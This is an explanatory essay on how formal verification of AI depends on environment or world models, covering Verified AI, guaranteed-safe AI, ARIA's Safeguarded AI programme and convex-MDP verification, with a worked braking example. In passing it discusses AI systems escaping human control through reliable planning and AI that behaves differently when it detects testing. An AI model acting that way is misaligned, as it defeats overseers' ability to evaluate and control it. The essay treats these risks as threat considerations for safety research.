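# Environment models in verified AI and world models in guaranteed-safe AI

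## What it means to prove safety relative to a model

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets its specification. Chip designers and software firms use it for parts whose failure would be very expensive, because a proof covers every possible input, not just those somebody thought to test. Since 2016, several groups of researchers have tried to extend the method to AI, first to cars and aircraft that rely on neural networks and later to AI agents with no single fixed job. Proofs apply to mathematical objects, so before anyone can prove that a car is safe on a road, somebody has to write a mathematical description of the road and everything on it that matters. The proof then holds for the description, and whether it also holds on the actual road depends on how well the description fits.

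Researchers in Verified AI call this description the environment model. They aim to build AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurance that they meet mathematically stated requirements. Researchers in guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals that took its name in 2024, call the description the world model. Elsewhere in machine learning, a "world model" is usually a neural network that has learned to simulate its surroundings, which is only one way to get such a description. The two programmes share some authors and much of their reasoning, but they require very different things of the model.

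### One brake, two environments

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a procedure that takes a model $S$ of the system, a model $E$ of its environment, and the property $\Phi$ to prove. The verifier outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether $S$ satisfies $\Phi$ in $E$. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which $\Phi$ fails. Some verifiers also support a "yes" with a certificate that others can check.

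Their illustration is an automatic emergency brake. Suppose a car follows another at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a gap of 20 metres; all the figures in this example are invented. $S$ is the braking system: a camera, a neural network that picks out the lead car in the image, and a controller. Half a second after the lead car starts to brake, the controller brakes at 8 metres per second squared until the car stops. $\Phi$ is the requirement that the gap never falls below 2 metres. In the initial $E$, there is one lead car in the lane, also travelling at 20 metres per second, and its driver may brake at any moment and in any pattern, but never harder than 8 metres per second squared.

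From the moment the lead car starts to brake, the following car covers 10 metres during the half-second delay and 25 metres while braking, for a total of 35 metres. The lead car covers at least 25 metres, because $E$ allows no harder braking. In the worst case, the gap therefore shrinks steadily from 20 metres to 10 and stays there. If the lead driver brakes more gently or intermittently, the lead car is always at least as far along the road as it would have been under the hardest braking, so the gap is at least as large and the verifier returns "yes".

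Suppose $E$ also allows the lead car to hit a stationary lorry and stop within 5 metres. The following car still needs 35 metres to stop but has only 25. The verifier now returns "no", with the crash as its counterexample, even though the brake, the network and the requirement are unchanged. "Proved safe" is therefore an incomplete claim without $E$, and a manufacturer who made it without supplying $E$ would tell the public very little.

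### Listing what may happen, and saying how often

The environment model in this example lists what the lead driver may do without assigning probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. The proof must hold for every behaviour on the list, however rare, so nobody needs to know how often each one occurs.

A generous list has a useful property. Write $B(E)$ for the set of behaviours that the model allows and $B(\text{road})$ for those that can really happen. If

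$$B(\text{road}) \subseteq B(E),$$

then whatever a verifier proves for all of $B(E)$ holds on the road as well. A model of this kind is an over-approximation: it allows everything the real environment can do, and possibly more. An engineer who does not know exactly how hard cars can brake can put in a figure that is surely too high and lose nothing in soundness.

When the verifier answers "no", its counterexample may depend on something that the model allows and the world does not. If $E$ allows a car from the next lane to appear one metre ahead at any time and at any speed, every emergency braking system fails verification, even the good ones. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry make this criticism of purely nondeterministic models of traffic. Other drivers could conceivably do so many things that an accident may always be possible, and the engineer gets too many false alarms.

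Adding probabilities to the model can solve this problem. Suppose accident records support the estimate that a lead car stops dead against an obstacle on at most one trip in a million. The gap can still fall below 2 metres, but the verifier can now prove that this happens on at most one trip in a million, and a regulator who tolerates one in a hundred thousand can accept the brake. However, someone has to justify the estimate. If the records come from dry motorways and the cars are sold in a foggy country, the records no longer support the estimate or the bound that depends on it.

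Often nobody can justify one particular probability, a situation economists and philosophers call Knightian uncertainty. The sensible modeller then writes down a range, or a set of candidate distributions, and requires the proof to hold for all of them. Much of the later technical work combines these elements, for instance in convex MDPs, which model step-by-step decisions using transition probabilities known only to lie within certain sets.

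### The Verified AI agenda

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* began as a response to a call for white papers for Carnegie Mellon University's June 2016 workshop on safety and control for AI. Its three authors published the first version that July and revised it in October 2017 and again in 2020. The paper lists five challenges: environment modelling, formal specification, modelling systems that learn, computational engines that scale, and methods for designing systems that are correct from the start.

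Environment modelling comes first on the list, and there is good reason to put it there. Engineers tend to use machine learning when the environment is too varied to describe by rules, but verification then requires them to describe it. In ordinary practice they use training data in place of a description, and nobody writes down what the data leave out.

At Columbia University, Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, put the task in one line:

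$$E, M \models P$$

Here $M$ is the system, $P$ is the property, and $\models$ means "satisfies". Her $M$ and $P$ correspond to $S$ and $\Phi$ in the Berkeley paper. If $M$ is the code that drives a printer or a disk, $E$ might be a model of the operating system. If $M$ is a self-driving car, $E$ includes traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings. She explains that she writes $E$ out to make the assumptions explicit.

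Wing then goes a step further down, from the car to the neural network inside it. A network meets its environment only as data, so she proposes a second form of the task,

$$D, M \models P,$$

in which $M$ is now the learned component and $D$ is the data, including data that nobody has seen yet. One could specify $D$ as a probability distribution, or as a random process that generates inputs. Classical verification proves things for all inputs, but nobody wants a network to work on every distribution whatever, only on those that the real world might produce. So someone has to say which distributions those are.

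This leads her to ask how anyone can trust the specification of $D$. Its assumptions look like those used to build the network, so checking the network against them would be circular. She points out that older verification has the same problem, since it also assumes that $E$ and $P$ are right, and engineers often amend them halfway through a proof. She offers two ways to break the circle. One is to validate $D$ separately, using the tools statisticians use to criticise their models. The other is to start with a specification small enough for a person to check by eye and refine it step by step. Both are reasonable, but neither removes the difficulty. Statistical checks are limited to the data that has been collected, and a person checking by eye can miss cases they don't imagine. An automatic brake could therefore pass both checks even if its designers had never photographed a lorry lying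 on its side.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's 2022 version of their agenda, published in *Communications of the ACM*, divides the environment challenge into three problems: uncertainty, unknown variables and human behaviour. The lead car's braking is an example of uncertainty, because the modeller knows which quantity to model but not its value.

An unknown variable is a worse problem than a wrong value. Suppose that low sun dazzles the camera, so that the brake reacts after one and a half seconds instead of half a second. The following car then needs 55 metres to stop but has only 45, even if the lead car merely brakes hard. The original $E$ has no variable for the sun. This problem seldom arises in traditional verification, because a device driver interacts with the operating system only through a fixed interface, while a car senses the world through noisy sensors that pick up only part of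 it. The three authors suggest working backwards from the system to the assumptions it needs, and monitoring those assumptions while the system runs.

The human behaviour to be modelled includes that of the driver ahead and the driver of the car with the automatic brake, who may brake before the system does or swerve. The paper found hand-written models of people too rigid and learned models too dependent on the quality of their data. It recommended combining the two in a model that keeps learning.

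### Guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) name a family of approaches that they believe already existed. They do not claim that the basic architecture is new, and they trace its parts to Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver of 1961. They define a guaranteed-safe AI system (Definition 3.1) as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced jointly by a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable) and a verifier.

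Under the definition, the specification has to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation increases. The world model has to cover everything relevant to the specification that the AI system and its surroundings might bring about in future, with conservative over-approximation "if feasible".

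An appendix gives the mathematics. Let $W$ be the possible states of the world, $A$ the actions open to the AI system and $O$ the observations it may receive. A world model is a function

$$m : W \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times W)),$$

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes next and what state the world is in next. The word "set" lets one formula hold all the kinds of uncertainty described above. A set with a single distribution in it is an ordinary probabilistic model. A set of certainties, one for each thing that may happen, is nondeterminism. Anything in between, such as a crash rate somewhere between one in ten million and one in a million, expresses Knightian uncertainty.

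The AI system is a policy $\pi$, a rule that chooses an action based on the history of observations and actions. The specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy $\pi$ and world model $m$. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. For the brake, $\psi(\pi, m)$ might be the probability of coming within 2 metres of the lead car on a trip. Here $\pi$, $m$ and $\psi$ take the places of $S$, $E$ and $\Phi$. Because $\psi$ needs both arguments, a policy has no safety value in this scheme without a world model.

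The words "if feasible" deserve some suspicion, because over-approximation allows a proof about the model to carry over to the world. Where nobody can achieve it, the guarantee is only as good as the modellers' best guess. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that models can be wrong and calculate how much this weakens the guarantee. If the model errs with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and the verifier has proved the specification over $n$ steps, then the system will satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in ten thousand and a thousand steps (invented figures again), that lower bound is about 90 per cent, even though the proof is certain relative to the model. The calculation is sound, but the proof cannot supply $\epsilon$, which has to be established separately.

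Their answer to people who think the world is too complex to model is that every safety claim relies on assumptions about the environment, including claims based on testing. A developer whose car has driven a million miles without intervention may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But that conclusion applies only in the same operating conditions, and it can stop holding if human drivers learn to behave more aggressively around such cars. A world model writes such assumptions down. This seems right, and it is a reason to prefer written assumptions to unwritten ones, but it gives no reason to believe that the written assumptions are true.

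Dalrymple was meanwhile directing a programme to put the idea into practice at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, first came out in February 2024. It proposes a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the real-world consequences of an AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate one in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, but ARIA has since changed the programme's direction.

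The thesis argues that proving physical safety requires a model of the surroundings. Some properties, such as whether a network still recognises a car after someone alters a few pixels, concern only a system's inputs and outputs, so one can state and prove them without describing a road. Physical safety always concerns the surroundings too. "The car does not hit anything" is a statement about where objects end up, so even stating it mathematically requires a model in which objects have positions and move. Because everything else depends on the model, Dalrymple calls it the "root of trust" for certification and concludes that teams of humans must audit it. The model's language must therefore be one that people can read and verification tools can process.

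### What came down from the older agenda, and what changed

The two programmes share authors. Seshia is a core author of the 2024 paper, and Wing is a contributing one. The paper names both Wing's agenda and that of Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry among the "central examples" of the new family, and refers readers to the latter for the details of verification. Its example of a self-driving car could have come from the Verified AI literature. It combines a set of driving scenarios, including models of the other road users and the weather, with monitors that check the assumptions on the road. The scenarios might be written in Scenic, a language Seshia's group helped design for the purpose. In the abstract of the talk *Towards Verified AI-Based Autonomy*, Seshia writes "environment/world modeling", as if the two terms were interchangeable.

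Still, this is only one of the paper's several origins. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple trace it to the AI safety summit at Bletchley, where they discovered how similar their agendas were. Those agendas grew out of worry about AI systems more intelligent than people, and cars were never the main concern.

That origin explains the biggest change, which is in scope. In the older work, an engineer started with a particular machine and decided how much of its surroundings to model. In Definition 3.1, the specification determines what the model must cover. If the brake's specification changes from "keep 2 metres from the lead car" to "cause no harm to anyone", the model must also include the car behind, which may hit the braking car if it brakes hard, and that car's driver. It may also need to include any habit people form of paying less attention once they own a car that brakes by itself.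 Dalrymple and colleagues say that the model need not be complete and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the use, but if the specification is broad enough, this does little to reduce what the model must cover.

The range of systems has widened too. Besides the self-driving car, the 2024 paper discusses a household robot, a medical adviser whose world model is a model of the human body, a screener of DNA orders that needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and an agent that designs climate interventions. The paper ranks ways of building world models on six levels, from the lowest, which has no explicit model, to the highest, which doesn't need one. It expects machines to write much of the model when the subject is too complex for people. An engineer could limit the braking problem to a lane, a lead car and a top speed, but the climate agent's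 world model has to include both the climate and the ecosystem because its specification requires the first to be stable and the second to be healthy.

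## Choosing the application and the limits of the model

An engineer has to decide which part of the world goes into $E$ before deciding how to describe it. Much of the later difficulty depends on this choice, because some parts of the world affect a machine only through a narrow channel that somebody designed, while others can affect it in ways nobody has thought of.

### Caches, drivers and city traffic

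*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* uses device drivers and cache coherence protocols as its examples of successful verification. A processor with several cores keeps a private copy of recently used data beside each core, because main memory is slow. When one core changes a value, the other cores' copies go out of date, and a cache coherence protocol is the set of rules that stops any core from reading a stale copy. The protocol's environment includes every program that anyone will ever run on the chip, but a program can affect the protocol only by making a core read an address, write to an address or drop a copy to free space. The environment model can therefore be one sentence long: any core may do any of these things at any time.

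A device driver and an operating system also interact through a fixed list of function calls. In both cases the interface between $S$ and $E$ is well defined, so engineers can leave the environment unknown and model it nondeterministically, with a few constraints.

The generous model also raises hardly any false alarms here. Chip designers want the protocol to work for every sequence of requests, including absurd ones, because customers may write absurd programs. Any sequence the verifier finds that ends in a stale read is therefore a bug that has to be fixed. A similarly generous model of a road would raise more false alarms, because nobody expects a car to survive every conceivable sequence of events.

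Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry consider an autonomous car in a city at rush hour. They doubt that anyone can precisely define all the variables a model of this environment would need, let alone all the behaviours. The specification provides a starting point. If the car must keep a minimum distance from every object, the model needs distances and the car needs sensors to measure them. They suggest the car might also track traffic lights, the number of nearby vehicles, the speed of each, whether a person is driving it, and what that person seems to intend. These are all sensible things to track, but the engineer has no way to know when the list is complete. For example, it omits oil on the road, which can cause a crash.

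A car's camera also has a fixed interface, a grid of numbers, but verifying the brake requires a description of which images go with which roads. Take an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels with three colour values per pixel, each an integer from 0 to 255. There are exactly $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ such images, and an engineer could reuse the one-sentence model that worked for the cache and say that any image may arrive at any time. But then no brake passes verification, because the model allows the camera to show an empty road while the lead car is stopping. To write a description that links images to roads, the engineer has to know about sun, spray, dirt on the lens and anything else that affects how the road appears in the image.

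### Three grades of ignorance

*CORSI E RICORSI*, a set of lecture slides on AI and its verification by the Berkeley professor Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, ranks what a modeller may not know by difficulty, under the heading "Know Your Assumptions!". The easiest case is when only the values of parameters are unknown, which the slides address with probabilistic programs. Unknown behaviours or dynamics are harder, and the remedy is to learn models from data or interaction. The hardest case is when the modeller doesn't know which agents and objects are present. For this the slides suggest Seshia's "introspective" modelling, which derives the assumptions the system needs from the system itself.

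In the braking example, whose figures are all invented, the lead car's hardest possible braking is an unknown parameter. The original $E$ set it at 8 metres per second squared, but an engineer who suspects that some cars manage 10 can use 10 instead. The lead car then covers at least 20 metres while stopping and the following car needs 35, so the gap shrinks from 20 metres to 5 and the verifier still returns "yes". It returns "yes" for values up to about 11.7, so the engineer can be quite unsure of this number and still have a proof.

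Behaviour is harder to get right. The original $E$ allows the lead driver to brake in any pattern, but it does not allow the lead car to move backwards. Suppose the two cars stop on a hill, 10 metres apart, and the lead car rolls back 9 metres. The remaining gap of 1 metre violates the specification, even though every number in the model was right. To repair the model, the engineer has to add backward motion and find out how far cars roll on hills before their drivers notice.

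Now suppose a mattress falls off the lead car's roof, slides 10 metres and stops 30 metres ahead of where the following car was when the mattress fell. The following car needs 35 metres to stop, even if its brake responds as promptly as it would to a car. The brake may not respond at all, because its neural network is meant to detect lead cars, not mattresses. Meanwhile the lead car drives on at 20 metres per second, and everything in $E$ about it remains true. No change to the lead car's parameters or behaviour would have added the mattress to the model.

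The grades are less fixed than they look on the slide. Low sun was missing from the original model, but once an engineer thinks of it, she can represent its effect as a parameter, such as a reaction time between half a second and one and a half seconds. She can sometimes cover an object without thinking of it. The stationary lorry in the earlier example stopped the lead car within 5 metres, a deceleration of 40 metres per second squared. A model that allows the lead car to decelerate that hard covers the lorry, and also a bridge pillar or a fallen tree in the lead car's path. This works because these objects affect the following car through a variable already in the model, which is not true of the mattress.

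Covering unnamed causes in this way requires a larger gap. At 20 metres, the brake cannot handle either the dazzled camera or the sudden stop. At 32 metres, it could handle either one, but not both together. In heavy traffic, other drivers would soon pull into a gap that size, and the manufacturer would then have to model them too.

### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal, that the world may be too complicated for anyone to model accurately enough, even in principle, for example because of chaotic dynamics. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, that AI systems dangerous enough to worry about need accurate models, and that every other approach to safety also depends on assumptions about the world.

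Including the uncertainty keeps the guarantee from being overstated, because a modeller who knows less gets a weaker guarantee. But the guarantee can become too weak to be useful. If nobody has any idea how often things fall off cars, the only defensible range for the probability on a given trip is from 0 to 1, and the verifier will then prove only that the chance of a collision is at most 1.

Their formula for a model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step shows how good the evidence must be. If the braking model advances in tenths of a second, an hour of driving is 36,000 steps, and $\epsilon$ must be below about 2.8 in ten million to keep the guarantee at 99 per cent for that hour. An engineer needs a great deal of evidence from real roads to reach that figure, however candid she is about what she doesn't know.

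The formalism also has trouble representing ignorance about which states are possible. The world model of Dalrymple and colleagues is a function on a set $W$ of possible states, and the modeller has to choose $W$ before describing what may happen in it. She can then use sets of probability distributions over $W$ to express any degree of doubt about the things that $W$ includes. But if no state in $W$ includes a mattress, adding doubt about the lead car does not make up for the omission. The only remaining allowance for everything nobody thought of is a single number, $\epsilon$. Dalrymple and colleagues concede something close to this in a footnote. Even a perfect model of physical dynamics, they write, would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physics alone. They would infer such facts from data and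 treat the result conservatively.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if the world is predictable enough for an AI system to be a serious danger, it is predictable enough for people to have a sufficiently accurate world model. In many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI system escapes human control by devising a complicated plan and carrying it out reliably, which requires it to predict what its actions will lead to. If the world is too chaotic for that, such plans will tend to fail and there is less to fear.

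I think there is a gap in this argument, because a plan and a guarantee need different things from a model.

Proving a house secure requires knowing about every unlocked window, while a burglar needs to know about only one. Similarly, a verifier has to cover the unpredictable parts of the world, while a planner can choose a route through the predictable parts and correct course along the way. Some dangers also don't come from reliable planning. An automatic brake with a dazzled sensor can kill people by mistake, without an accurate model of anything.

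Even if the success of a capable, dangerous AI would show that an accurate model exists, it would not show that people could check that model. The model may exist only as billions of numbers inside the AI's own neural network, where no auditor can read it. In his thesis for ARIA, Dalrymple calls for teams of humans to audit the world model, so an unreadable one would not be enough. Where people are part of the environment, Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and they point out that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

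They deal with this by modelling people nondeterministically, as in the braking example. "The driver ahead may brake at any moment, but never harder than 8 metres per second squared" is a model of a person that anyone can read. It describes a driver very poorly, but this does no harm because so little of what the driver does affects the gap between the cars. When a system gives people medical advice, almost anything the patient does next may matter. A short list of possible reactions would leave out some that real patients have, and if the list were long enough to include them, no system could be shown to be safe.

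The remaining answer is that every safety method rests on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any means. That may be right if "ensure" means "prove". But different methods need different assumptions, and testing has an advantage with variables that nobody has named. A million miles of test driving will include low sun even if nobody thought to put it in a model. Testers must make the large assumption that future roads will resemble the test roads, but they can do so without listing everything on them. Testing can also miss things. A million miles in a warm country include no black ice, and an AI system that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each.

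The history of engineering gives their view some support. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. But a bridge, like a cache, is easier to model than a city street, because the designer can list most of what acts on it (weight, wind, water, temperature) and add a margin for error. The complexity objection seems weak against such systems and against a brake with a narrow specification, but it is much stronger against a climate agent that must keep the ecosystem healthy.

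Dalrymple and colleagues accept some of this in practice. They would let one system combine rigorous models of its own sensors with looser models of the people around it. In their example, a self-driving car has to meet its full specification only within a stated set of scenarios. Outside them, a backup system maintains a smaller set of safety requirements under weaker assumptions. They also recommend starting with tasks that need no complex world model, such as building a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

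### ARIA's first applications

ARIA had to make this choice for its publicly funded £59m Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally combined work on modelling languages and tools, an £18m award for machine learning, and a strand for applications. Dalrymple's call for the applications strand gave energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications networks as examples, but not driving, which the research papers often use.

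Early projects show some of the work involved in finding out what belongs in such a model. The start-up HASH ran a project called SAILS to make pharmaceutical supply chains more resilient. According to ARIA's programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in those supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. University of Oxford (2025) announced a project by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker on AI systems that analyse business processes. They planned to obtain quantitative guarantees using probabilistic models of those processes and PRISM, a set of verification tools.

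These domains are harder to model than a cache but easier than a city street. A company records orders and deliveries in a database, so part of the interface is already written down. But a flood or a strike can also delay a delivery, and the model has a variable for each only if one of the 80 interviewees mentioned it.

### The pivot of November 2025

ARIA changed the programme's direction before most of this work had finished. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview dated 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped the selection process for the £18m machine-learning award. Over the previous year, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected. The award was meant to fund the development of AI abilities that the programme would need, and he now expected many of them to arrive soon without ARIA's help. He had already thought it more likely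 than not that he would select nobody. ARIA would instead focus on the modelling and proof tools, and extend them beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas.

Dalrymple also had a new demonstration in mind, a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once ran on dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where AI is making sophisticated attacks available to more people. He gave two reasons for moving towards applications like this. First, if AI was going to change society sooner than expected, the programme had to have an effect sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology. Second, people would need tools for overseeing AI systems as those systems took on longer research tasks.

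In the following months, ARIA cancelled its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes. First-phase projects were to run to their scheduled end. The applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chat interface. The plan had assumed that developers might not openly release high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses, but ARIA now believed that events had disproved this. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director.

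Ammann's second programme thesis, published in May 2026, moves the £18m to tooling and makes cybersecurity the initial focus. The 2024 thesis aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. She describes the need in cybersecurity as urgent and the potential for progress as unusually strong. As evidence that verified software can withstand attack, she cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components held up when teams of experts tried to break into real systems, including a helicopter that carries people.

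### How closed is a computer?

None of these reasons is about interfaces, so the claim that ARIA went back to domains with clearer ones is an inference, but there is some evidence for it. ARIA's cybersecurity call of May 2026 defines "pure cyber" as operations that an attacker conducts by sending bits through wires, and concludes that the attack surface is "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". That description would not fit rush-hour traffic. The second thesis's long appendix of possible applications also includes cache coherence, which Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry used as an example of what verification already did well.

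There is evidence against reading too much into this change. The same appendix lists climate prediction, clinical trials and robots working among people. Ammann intends to move on to embedded systems, energy and transport as the tools improve, and ARIA is still funding a modelling language broad enough to describe them. The pace of AI progress may well explain the whole change.

Even with a clear interface, a proof can take a lot of labour. According to the call, verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that labour, since a small trusted program can check a proof no matter who or what found it. The interface inside a computer is also less clear than the cache example suggests. Manufacturers typically specify a processor's instructions in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and ambiguities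 are discovered when two implementations behave differently. The source code also depends on a compiler and hardware, and an attacker can exploit any layer that the proof does not cover.

ARIA's call gets its bounded surface partly by excluding, in a footnote, social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels (signals such as power consumption that leak information). ARIA calls these real and consequential, and says that defenders must deal with them by other means. It cites an estimate that pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, which would put most of the damage outside the call's scope.

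ARIA planned for some of this. Its call warns that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may omit real attack paths, and that assumptions may fail once people start using the software. It pairs the teams that build and verify components with an independent red team paid to break them. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building and proving, one week of attack, and one week to review the results and choose the next target. This is a sensible way to look for missing variables, because attackers aren't limited to the ones the modeller listed. It works better for software than it would for cars, since a team can attack a firewall thousands of times in a week without hurting anyone.

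The call offered £20m for three to six building teams and one red team. ARIA has since committed £22m to eight projects, which will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. According to ARIA's programme page, their targets range from containing AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether progress beyond cybersecurity will justify another call for applications that year.

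## Representing uncertainty about the environment

After choosing the model's variables, an engineer has to write down what she knows about each one. She usually knows some much better than others. She may have a year of test results for her own brake but only a rough idea of how often other drivers brake hard. How she writes this down can change the verifier's answer by a factor of 60, even if the car and the road stay the same.

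### Four models of the same hundred encounters

Suppose a car with the automatic brake follows other cars on 100 occasions. In each encounter the lead car brakes hard with probability $p$. If it does, the automatic brake fails with probability $q$ and the cars collide. The engineer believes that $p$ lies between 0.01 and 0.03 and $q$ between 0.001 and 0.002 (all these figures are invented). If both values stay fixed, the chance of at least one collision is

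$$1-(1-pq)^{100}.$$

She could use a single probability distribution and set both values at their midpoints, 0.02 and 0.0015, which gives an answer of about 0.3 per cent. This is a sensible best estimate for comparing two brakes or setting an insurance premium. But it isn't a guarantee, because the model no longer includes her uncertainty about the inputs.

At the other extreme, she could use pure nondeterminism and specify only that the lead car may or may not brake hard and that the brake may or may not work. This model allows a collision in the first encounter, so the verifier returns "no", and she learns only that brakes can fail.

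A Markov decision process (MDP) combines the two. It has a set of states, each with one or more actions, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In planning, the actions are usually the machine's own choices. In verification, they can instead represent whatever the environment may do, and the verifier computes which choices make failure most likely. Here the engineer can leave hard braking as a choice without a probability and set $q$ to 0.002. In the worst case, the lead car brakes hard every time, and the chance of a collision is 18 per cent.

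Finally, she can keep both ranges and find the worst case within them, which is 0.6 per cent, when $p$ is 0.03 and $q$ is 0.002.

| Model | What the engineer must justify | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution, at the midpoints | $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.0015$ | about 0.3% |
| Ranges for both values | $p \le 0.03$ and $q \le 0.002$ | at most 0.6% |
| Hard braking nondeterministic | $q \le 0.002$ | at most 18% |
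| Everything nondeterministic | nothing | at most 100% |

If a regulator tolerates 1 per cent, the ranges are enough to approve the brake. If the limit is 0.5 per cent, the brake passes at the midpoints but not across the full ranges, so the engineer has to improve the brake or learn more about other drivers. Evidence that $p$ never exceeds 0.02 would bring her bound down to 0.4 per cent.

The 18 per cent figure holds however other drivers behave. It looks absurd for ordinary traffic, but it is the right figure to worry about if some drivers brake on purpose, for instance to stage an accident for the insurance money.

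She could also put a probability distribution on $p$ and $q$. If she considers every pair of values in the ranges equally likely, there is about a 4 per cent chance that the true risk exceeds 0.5 per cent. Badings (2025) developed verification methods for models with such a prior. The methods sample parameter values, and their guarantees hold with high confidence whatever the shape of the prior. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2024) similarly considered a distribution over MDPs within an uncertain set. This approach gives the engineer more information than a worst case does, but someone has to justify the prior. An engineer who thinks the true values are near the top of their ranges will get a more pessimistic answer from the same ranges.

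### How a verifier finds the worst case

The worst corner was easy to find by eye. *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (Puggelli, Li, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2013) showed how to find it efficiently in large models. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* later recommended that paper's formalism for probabilities learned from data.

A convex MDP has finitely many states and actions. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it has a set $F_s^a$ of probability distributions over the next state. At each step, an action is chosen, then what the literature calls "nature" picks a distribution from $F_s^a$, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. Nature's picks have no assigned probabilities, so a proof has to cover all of them.

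A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of any two distributions in it. Including the mixtures does not change the worst-case chance of a collision, because the chance under a mixture lies between the chances under the two distributions being mixed.

The uncertainty set can have several shapes. Intervals give each transition probability a lower and an upper limit, and they suit probabilities that were estimated separately. A likelihood region contains the distributions that explain the recorded data well enough. Suppose the lead car braked hard in 15 of 1,000 recorded encounters. A hard-braking probability of 3 per cent makes that record less than a hundredth as likely as a probability of 1.5 per cent does, so a moderately strict region excludes 3 per cent. An ellipsoid approximates such a region and is easier to compute with.

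The shape of the uncertainty set can change decisions as well as computed values. Puggelli and colleagues cite an investment problem in which intervals led to putting all the money into one asset, because they allowed every asset to do badly at once. An ellipsoid led to spreading the money across assets, which was more profitable.

To find the worst case, let $x_s$ be the highest possible probability of a collision starting from state $s$. It satisfies

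$$x_s = \max_{a}\ \max_{f \in F_s^a}\ \sum_{s'} f(s')\,x_{s'}.$$

In the braking example, write $v_n$ for the worst chance of a collision with $n$ encounters left. Then $v_0 = 0$ and

$$v_n = \max_{p,q}\,\bigl[\,v_{n-1} + pq\,(1 - v_{n-1})\,\bigr].$$

The part in round brackets is never negative, so the largest $p$ and $q$ give the worst case at every step. After 100 steps, the result is 0.6 per cent.

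The sets generally contain infinitely many distributions, so a verifier can't try them one by one. With intervals it could try only the corners, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of states. Puggelli and colleagues instead write the whole problem as one optimisation, which minimises the $x_s$ subject to each $x_s$ being at least as large as the inner maximum for every action. They then replace each inner maximum with its dual, a minimisation problem with the same answer. Any feasible solution of the dual gives a number at least as high as the true maximum, so $x_s$ can't fall below that maximum, and the outer minimisation lowers the number until it is exact. With intervals, this turns the whole problem into a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

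The properties they verify are written in PCTL, or probabilistic computation tree logic. For example,

$$P_{\le 0.01}\,[\,\neg\,\text{arrived}\ \ U\ \ \text{collision}\,]$$

means that the chance of a collision before the car arrives is at most 1 per cent. The $U$ stands for "until", and one such statement may contain others. Puggelli and colleagues proved that a verifier can check any PCTL property without a step limit in time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the formula. Adding uncertainty therefore doesn't move the problem into a harder class, since ordinary Markov chains also need polynomial time.

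If a property has a step limit, such as "within 10,000 steps", the time needed to check it grows in proportion to the limit. When the transition probabilities are exact, repeatedly squaring their matrix makes it possible to skip ahead. This doesn't work when the probabilities are uncertain, because the matrix may change at every step.

### The conditions on the result

The theorem requires the model to have finitely many states and the dual problem to be jointly convex in all its variables. This convexity has been proved for intervals, ellipsoids and likelihood regions. The remaining conditions restrict what an engineer can specify about the road.

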